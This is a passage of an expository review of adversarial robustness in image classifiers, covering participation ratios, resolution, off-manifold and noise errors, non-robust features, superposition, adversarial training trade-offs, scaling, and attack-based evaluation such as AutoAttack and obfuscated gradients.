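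Across the 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios. The ratio was about 250 for the most robust networks, still far above the value for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

The correlation is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems, because the participation ratio partly measures robustness around noise images. Random noise varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. If a slight change makes a network classify a noise image as a cat with high confidence, the finished sample is still almost pure noise, and its participation ratio has to be close to 3,072. The ratio can fall substantially only when the search must move far from its starting point, as it must if small changes barely affect the network's output. Salvatore and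 colleagues also ran the search from photographs and found that the distances closely tracked those from noise.

Results for OpenAI's CLIP are a reason to suspect the same thing. CLIP's ratio was above 135,000 for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and no different for a string of random letters. Strictly speaking, all these sets have the full dimension of the image space, because an image with confidence above 90% stays above 90% after a small enough change. The estimates describe a set's shape, which could as easily be a consequence of robustness as a cause of it.

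Robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A 90% confidence threshold therefore selects extreme inputs for a robust network but typical ones for an ordinary network.

In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some sampled images for the classes with the lowest ratios (80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses) were recognisable animals. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000 and all the samples looked like noise. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. Someone would have to do that, and check whether robust accuracy rises, to show that the dimension matters in its own right.

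### The same images at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took three collections of images (photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images) and shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. For each collection and size, they trained four architectures in four versions, for a total of 192 networks. One version used ordinary training, one used adversarial training, and two cleaned up the input first, by JPEG compression or denoising.

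For every network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool it on each correctly classified image, and recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of them. The table shows the most robust network at each size. Each Euclidean length is the square root of the product of the mean squared change and the number of pixel values.

| Collection | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Euclidean length, 64 × 64 | Euclidean length, 400 × 400 |
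|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 667 millionths | 43 millionths | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 316 millionths | 57 millionths | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 71 millionths | 3 millionths | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At higher resolution, the change an attack needs per pixel value is 6 to 23 times smaller, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that higher resolution makes attacks easier. But the total length of the perturbation increases in all three datasets, so at a fixed Euclidean radius, the best high-resolution network would count as more robust than the best low-resolution one.

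The per-pixel comparison is closer to what people see. A 400 × 400 image, treated as a vector of pixel values, has about 6.25 times the Euclidean length of the same picture at 64 × 64. If the extra pixels only repeated their neighbours, the perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier would grow by the same factor, as Shafahi and colleagues proved for enlarged digits. The perturbation needed to fool these networks grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.7. Relative to the length of the image, the networks became more fragile, while their accuracy on unperturbed images mostly improved.

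The training procedure may have contributed to the trend for adversarially trained networks. It used at most 200 attack steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If that size is a Euclidean length, the training perturbations were never longer than 2, which is a much smaller change per pixel in a large image than in a small one. Ordinary networks show the trend too, without this complication. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the food images, the mean squared change fell from 13.5 to 1.7 millionths. On the AI-generated images, even the total length fell for this architecture, from about 0.29 to 0.16.

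Forcing a network to output one particular wrong label required a mean squared change two to four times as large, averaged over the target labels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from high-dimensional geometry, the images or the design of the networks.

### Errors off the data manifold and errors in noise

None of these comparisons shows whether the nearby errors could occur as natural images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tried to find out by building a dataset with a known data manifold from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For each adversarial example from an ordinary PGD search, they looked for the closest image that these transformations could produce. It was almost always the original image, which means the perturbation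 had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

The *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* gives a reason to expect this. If training has made the loss almost constant along the manifold near an image, the loss must rise fastest in a direction nearly perpendicular to the manifold. But six numbers control the transformation of a letter, while the image has 784 pixels, so a random perturbation would also typically have over 99% of its length pointing off the manifold. The angle shows that these adversarial examples are not valid letters, but it doesn't explain how they differ from noise.

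Stutz and colleagues also ran a search that could change only the transformation, so every result was a valid letter. Failures still existed, but they were much harder to find. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, whose true manifold is unknown, they trained a generator for each class and searched among its outputs.

They then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more data, test error fell, and so did the success rate of the on-manifold search. The success rate of the ordinary search hardly changed, except with adversarial training. This is clear evidence that accuracy can improve without any gain in local robustness. On the faces, they also measured the average size of the perturbation and reached the same conclusion. This second measure matters because the ordinary search's success rate stayed near 100% throughout on some of their networks, which could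 have hidden differences in robustness.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially the same as ordinary generalization. That is reasonable for their data, whose manifolds have only six to ten dimensions, but it doesn't hold in general. A compact error region of tiny probability can be close to most samples in 500 dimensions, but not in six to ten. Gilmer and colleagues' network made no errors on 20 million test points from a sphere in 500 dimensions, yet it had errors on the sphere close to typical points.

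Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the same failures to a different kind of test error. They add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a correctly classified image and measure the share μ of noisy copies that the network gets wrong. If the decision boundary is flat, this share determines the distance from the clean image to the nearest error:

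d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise of this strength has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. Random noise as short as an adversarial perturbation almost never reaches an error, but noise at σ = 0.1 reaches one in 1% of samples, which is often enough to detect by sampling.

Network boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then compared the formula's predicted distance to the nearest error with the distance at which PGD found one. For most images the two distances were close. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found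 one at 0.189. But a search that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the formula can badly overestimate the distance to the nearest error if it counts only one kind of mistake.

They also apply a theorem showing that, for any network, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. It applies the concentration argument from the sphere to noise around a single photograph, so it requires no assumption about how photographs are distributed. However, it bounds only the distance from the noisy copies to an error, not the distance from the clean image. A network could have no errors near the clean image and still fail on 1% of the copies. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially comes close to this, because it resists small perturbations better than an ordinary network but does no better in noise.

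Removing a classifier's errors on noisy images is hard. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images with σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of new ones. An ImageNet network trained on noise was 57% accurate on very noisy images, but only 10% accurate when the images were loaded from JPEG-compressed files, although people can hardly see the compression and it was not chosen to fool the network.

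The two papers use "test error" differently, but their results are compatible. Stutz and colleagues vary the error on clean samples and find that it has little effect on ordinary adversarial examples, while Ford and colleagues find that the error on noisy samples predicts them well. A photograph with strong artificial noise is also off the data manifold, so both results suggest that most of the nearest errors lie outside the natural images, in regions that noise can reach. Fawzi and colleagues' measurements with a CIFAR-10 generator suggest the same, but this remains an inference for real photographs.

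### Predictive but fragile features

A network might fail just off the manifold because it relies on patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* develops this idea for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function g that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if the average of y · g(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker perturbs each image, within the allowed limits, to make y · g(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

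Average brightness could be such a feature. Suppose images in one class are brighter than those in the other by 0.01 on average, and each of their 3,072 pixel values varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variation nearly cancels in the average, so brightness alone identifies the class 99.7% of the time. But shifting every value by 0.01 toward the other class, less than a third of the usual radius, makes this rule wrong 99.7% of the time. Nothing in ordinary training discourages a classifier from using this feature, and test accuracy would only measure how well it works on unmodified images.

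The paper includes two experiments with altered training sets. In the first, the researchers used a robust network and a training image x. They adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to x, then gave it the label of x. The new training set should contain mainly features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness on the original test images. When the researchers built the set with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on it was accurate but had almost no robustness.

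In the second experiment, each image was perturbed slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, and was then labelled as that class. For example, a perturbed dog that the network classified as a cat was labelled "cat". To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled, yet a new network trained on it classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images well. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify real photographs, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples are only quirks of one network.

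The second experiment can test any kind of adversarial example, and some kinds fail. The paper acknowledges that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. Fragile features therefore explain only some adversarial examples.

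Researchers also dispute how useful the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test, in which a network has to learn good general-purpose representations of images from these features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions whether the features are as alien as they seem, suggesting that many of them respond to small parts of patterns that people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

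### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer with n neurons can store at most n features in directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Each active feature then also produces a signal for the features it overlaps with. These signals are small on ordinary images, and the network learns to suppress them, but an attacker can make them add up. If 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 makes the target look half active even when it is absent.

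Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. A network stores more features in superposition when they are rarer in the data, so they controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared. Across 30 networks, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training in turn reduced superposition, so that the networks stored fewer features and the features overlapped less.

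The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct, because no method exists for controlling or measuring superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, on ResNet18 networks with different levels of adversarial training. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another cause, but adversarial training could plausibly confine a network's activity to fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap.

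They also counted the autoencoder features active in the last group of layers. On average, clean images activated 126, PGD adversarial examples 351, and images from the one-step fast gradient sign method only 128. Interference predicts the rise for PGD, but any unfamiliar activity could also make an autoencoder activate more features.

Results from the mislabelled training set don't distinguish this account from the fragile-feature account. Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations that exploit superposition activate combinations of useful features, so a network could learn from them too. A network with room to store every feature separately should be much more robust if superposition is the cause, but would still be vulnerable if the cause is fragile patterns in the data.

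Neither the data nor the number of neurons alone seems to determine robustness. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks had the same data and number of neurons, but the share of images with a robustness proof still differed widely. In Gorton and Lewis's small networks, adversarial training often increased robustness more than the reduction in superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that which features overlap also matters.

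## What training for robustness does to accuracy

Comparing trained networks shows how much robustness varies at a given accuracy. Adversarial training allows a more direct test, in which researchers deliberately raise robustness and measure the effect on accuracy. The architecture and training images can stay the same, because adversarial training changes only the quantity that training minimises. In some experiments, it raises robust accuracy by tens of percentage points without changing ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it usually lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten points, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable.

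### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss, as Mądry and colleagues proposed:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the outer minimum is training. With the attack settings that Bartoldson and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of one or two thousand labelled images and add a random perturbation of at most 8/255 to every pixel value.
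2. Keep the weights fixed and take ten PGD steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.
4. Discard the perturbed images and return to step 1 with a new batch and the new weights.

The search always attacks the current network, unlike the retraining on the box task, which reused one batch of old failures. Each step includes ten extra rounds of gradient computation, so it takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

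Many strong networks are trained with TRADES, a modified loss from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into the ordinary error rate and the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that have a point within the radius that it labels differently. The loss has a term for each part, and a number β sets the weight of the second.

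Yang and colleagues compared these methods on several datasets, using a ten-step PGD attack. This attack can miss adversarial examples, so the last column gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

| Images and radius | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 99.2% | 59.8% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% |
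| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | Adversarial | 90.3% | 82.3% |

On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose by 37 points while ordinary accuracy changed by 0.1, so a developer looking only at test accuracy would have seen almost no difference between the two networks. Restricted ImageNet sorts ImageNet photographs into a few broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects, which is much easier than the full 1,000-class task. Its radius here is also a sixth of the one for CIFAR-10, so the 82% does not show that ImageNet classification is nearly robust.

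The effect of robustness training on accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Accuracy under the worst such change rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Rotated and shifted photographs still look natural, which may be why training on them also helps with unaltered ones.

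### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. The first feature of each input equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the d other features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η can be as small as 3/√d. With d = 10,000, η can be 0.03, and the sign of any one of these features then matches y only 51% of the time.

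Together, the weak features predict the label better than the reliable feature does. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift that mean to the other side of zero, so that the sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The same change is far too small to turn the reliable feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

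Combining both kinds of feature doesn't avoid the conflict. In 5% of ordinary samples, the first feature points to the wrong class and the weak features almost always point to the right one. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of these samples wrong, so it must side with the weak features in at least four fifths of such disagreements. The attack creates the same kind of disagreement in the other 95% of samples, except that the weak features are now the misleading ones. The classifier again sides with them at least four times in five, which leaves it correct on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. Tsipras and colleagues prove the general version. If the first feature is right with probability p, a classifier with error rate e has robust accuracy of at most

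e · p / (1 − p).

Robust accuracy can be at most 76% when standard accuracy is 96%, and at most 95% when standard accuracy is 95%. Lowering standard accuracy from 99% to 95% therefore raises the limit on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%. More data cannot change this, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is part of the data distribution.

They also prove that the training objective determines which classifier training produces. When the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard linear method that minimises ordinary loss produces a classifier with over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss instead produces one whose accuracy and robust accuracy are both p.

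The example depends on a large radius, though. An attack of size 2η gives the weak features the same distribution they have in the other class. At a typical attacked point, they favour the other class by about 66 million to 1, while the first feature favours the original class by 19 to 1. The accurate classifier gives the most probable label for that point, so its answer would hardly count as a failure under the error-region definition. People's labels suggest that perturbations within the usual radii for photographs rarely change the true class. If so, this particular conflict should not arise there.

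### How much data robust learning needs

Robust learning can be harder even when a robust and accurate classifier exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two classes centred at θ and −θ, where θ is a d-dimensional vector of length √d. Each sample is its class's centre plus independent normal noise in every coordinate, with standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). If the constant of proportionality is small enough, a linear classifier that uses a single labelled sample as its weights has, with high probability, an error rate of at most 1%.

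A number of samples proportional to ε²√d is enough to keep robust error at or below 1% when a perturbation can change each coordinate by up to ε. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples, no learning method does noticeably better than guessing.

The difference arises from how errors in the weights affect a linear score. Suppose the classifier's weights are the average of n samples, each multiplied by its label. A new input's score is then d toward the correct class, on average. Each weight also contains a random error of about σ/√n, and on ordinary inputs these errors mostly cancel. An attacker can choose the sign of each change to the input so that the errors add up, which lowers the score by about ε·d·σ/√n. Keeping this reduction below d requires n to exceed ε²σ², where σ² is proportional to √d.

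At a fixed radius, the extra data needed therefore grows with the square root of the dimension. This root is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't use these numbers to predict how many images a network needs.

Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a trained network. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified almost all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. On MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was small.

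MNIST may give better results partly because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues consider inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust than to be accurate. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer value does not need the extra data, because rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1.

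In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested the importance of pixel values by rounding every MNIST pixel to black or white. A network trained on the rounded digits with a method for provable robustness had 97.65% accuracy and a robust error of at most 3.00%. On the original digits, the same method could only guarantee a robust error of at most 37.70%. They also blurred MNIST digits and changed the contrast of CIFAR-10 photographs by different amounts. Networks with ordinary training were about equally accurate on all versions of a dataset, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied greatly. High accuracy on a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how robust a network trained on it can become.

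### Is the cost in accuracy avoidable?

Yang and colleagues argue that the conflict in the Tsipras example does not apply to image benchmarks, because the classes there are well separated. Like Głuch and Urbanke, they prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists at radius r if the classes are far enough apart, in their case at least 2r. Their classifier simply gives each input the label of the nearest class. They measured a gap of 0.212 between differently labelled CIFAR-10 images, which allows a radius of 0.106, more than three times the usual radius. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the gap is 0.094 once three faulty images are removed, which allows a radius of 0.047.

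The rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. With a finite training set, the closest available substitute is nearest-neighbour classification, which has no such guarantee because a new photograph may be far from every training image of its class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distances in finite samples, which doesn't establish that the full distributions are separated. Their argument makes it likely that a robust and accurate classifier exists for these benchmarks, but doesn't show how to learn one.

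Their experiments also suggest that the difficulty is in learning. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was correct on about 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the TRADES network's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% at β = 6, while its ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

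Raghunathan and colleagues show how a shortage of data can create a trade-off between robustness and accuracy that isn't inherent in the distribution. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training sample is (0, 0, 1) with output 1. The linear rule with the smallest weights that fits this sample has weights (0, 0, 1). Now add the sample (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, just as adversarial training adds perturbed images with correct labels. The smallest weights that fit both samples are (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second, which was correctly zero, is now wrong.

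If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero and variances 1 and 9, adding the correct sample raises the average squared error from 1 to 2.5. Enough data to determine all three weights would remove the problem. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy by less as the training set grew.

Tsipras and colleagues had reported a different trend, in which adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it as the training set grew. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data can raise or lower the ordinary accuracy of robust models, or lower it before raising it. These results could all be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and others in which, for small perturbations, the gap in accuracy first widens with more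 data and then closes. If image classifiers behave the same way, the two experiments may have covered different stages of this pattern, but the analysis was tested only in simulations.

The extra data doesn't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, point out that checking whether a prediction stays the same under perturbation doesn't require knowing the correct label. Robust self-training uses this idea. An ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then goes through adversarial training on those images and the original ones. Raghunathan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, a radius of 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

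| Training | Unlabelled images | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial loss | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES loss | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images improved both accuracy and robustness for adversarial training, which supports the view that part of the trade-off comes from limited data. They did not improve the robustness of the ordinary network. Among the networks that used these images, the robust ones were still at least 4.6 points less accurate than the ordinary one, so the images reduced the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

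### The strongest CIFAR-10 networks

Bartoldson and colleagues used much more extra data, training their best network on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images from a generative model. It reached 93.68% test accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, where the previous record was 71.07%. The ordinary network that Yang and colleagues tested has slightly higher test accuracy, 93.81%, but their attack fooled it on every image.

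To find out what further scaling could achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million images. They fitted the loss with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. With good synthetic images, the most efficient use of extra compute is to increase N and D at about the same rate. The previous record-holders had used too large a network and too few images. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same amount of compute, did about one point better.

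The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. The study's best network needed a little over 10²¹. Such a long extrapolation is fragile and assumes the same family of networks and training method throughout. The figure for human performance, 90.46%, is also a rough estimate. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and the estimate assumes that people would get all the others right.

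The 2024 network was still the newest of the 18 that Salvatore and colleagues compared in March 2026, and they describe networks as far less robust than human vision. Some recent work tries to avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training instead of scaling it up. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) build a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards a similar state. The network never trains on adversarial examples. Before learning the labels, it learns to predict one altered version of an image from another.

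Habibi and colleagues report 86.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for networks with random components, at 8/255. Another of their tests shows that the second figure, which would apparently be a new record, is too high. Perturbations designed to fool a separate ResNet-50 reduced the network's accuracy to 70.59%. An attack on a different network should do less damage than one tailored to the target, so the tailored attack must have missed many perturbations that fool the network. The lower figure is the better upper limit on robust accuracy, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks may reduce it further.

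In the oscillator-based model, increasing the dimension of each oscillator from 2 to 4 raised accuracy to 92.06% but lowered accuracy under attack to 0.03%.

### Training a network to ignore real changes

A classifier can also fail by being too stable, giving the same output when the input's true class has changed. To construct such inputs, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that can run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They combined the values that determine one image's class scores with the remaining values from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but received exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. A search on an ordinary ResNet-152 produced similar images, so the problem isn't specific to reversible networks.

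These changes are large, and the networks were trained in the ordinary way. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual loss, which trains a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but not to use all the evidence. A network can be accurate on ordinary images without using features that people would consider decisive.

Adversarial training makes this problem worse if the radius is too large. Suppose a perturbation within the radius can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. A classifier that correctly labels the new image 5 has a high loss on it, because training still uses the label 3. PGD tries to maximize the loss, so it tends to find such images, and the weight update then makes the network more likely to label the 5 as a 3.

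On MNIST, no classifier can be both correct and robust within a radius of 0.4 of every digit. The closest digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, so some images lie within 0.4 of both and would need both labels. The experiments of Tramèr and colleagues show problems at smaller radii too. To find class-changing perturbations automatically, they slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes to match the original as closely as possible, then moved the original towards the best match. The more robust a network was to ordinary attacks, the more often it disagreed with people about the resulting images. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse on these images than networks with ordinary training.

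Training for robustness within a smaller radius makes a classifier less likely to keep its label when the object in the image changes, but more likely to change its label when the object stays the same. This tradeoff arises because perturbations of the same size can have very different effects on the image, depending on their direction. In one ImageNet example, a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird easy to recognise. A classifier that keeps its label everywhere within that distance of the original image correctly labels the noisy image as a goldfinch, but gives the pineapple the same label.

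Even at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 radius, some attacked images no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues identified such images, and for 39% of them, most people chose the same wrong label as the network. Their preliminary results suggest that the attacks used during training also produce such images. If so, adversarial training at this radius already teaches networks some wrong labels.

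## Testing a classifier by searching for failures

Most of the robust accuracies quoted so far are upper bounds, because they come from searches that can miss failures. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a developer who wants to support the claim has to show that no attack can succeed.

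Suppose a classifier labels 930 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and a search then breaks 400 of those. Robust accuracy is at most 53%, because 530 inputs remain. The attack success rate is 400/930, or 43%, because it excludes the 70 inputs the classifier already got wrong. Suppose a second search breaks only 300 inputs, but 50 of them survived the first search. The upper limit on robust accuracy then drops to 48%. Even a weaker search can improve the estimate, so evaluators should count an input as broken if any of their attacks breaks it. As an estimate for the whole data distribution, the 48% also has a sampling error of about 3 points in either direction.

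### Four attacks in one

PGD with fixed settings often misses failures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to its fixed step size and the loss it usually maximizes. That loss, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and two other classes scores of 6 and 2, so the correct class has a probability of about 98%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no labels, so the network is as robust as before. But the probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The computed gradient becomes zero, so PGD stays at its starting point.

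Croce and Hein's alternative loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

loss = −(z_y − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of the correct class. It equals −0.5 for both sets of scores in the example. Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that tend to fail on different networks and need no tuning:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss starts with steps of twice the radius. It halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
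2. Auto-PGD with the new loss aims at one wrong class at a time, for up to nine classes. On CIFAR-10 that is every wrong class.
3. FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within the radius.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error.

The table shows accuracy under each attack for four CIFAR-10 networks, at a radius of about 8/255. One network is from Mądry et al., and the others are from later papers by Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al.

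| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | Original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

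On Pang's network, the attack using the new loss found adversarial examples for every image, while the cross-entropy attack found them for almost none. On Xiao's network, FAB found none and the gradient-free attack did best. The attack using the new loss was the most dependable, staying within 12 points of the best single attack on every network.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in 48 cases, and in 13 of them the difference was more than 10 points. In the remaining case the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used a search with 180 restarts that needed much more computation.

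### Gradients that mislead the search

Some classifiers withstand PGD only because their gradients don't lead towards the errors. Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients and describe three causes. The classifier may contain steps that have no useful gradient, behave randomly, or run so many successive computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors of these defenses claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

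One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of bits that switch from 0 to 1 as the value passes successive thresholds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Most tiny changes to a pixel leave the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a change that crosses a threshold changes the network's input. The encoding was combined with adversarial training, using a search designed for it, and had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

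Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but computed the gradient as if each bit rose gradually. Their attack cut the network's accuracy to 30%. In the same study, Mądry and colleagues' network, which has no such encoding, was still 47% accurate under attack. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective because the network had trained only against a weak search.

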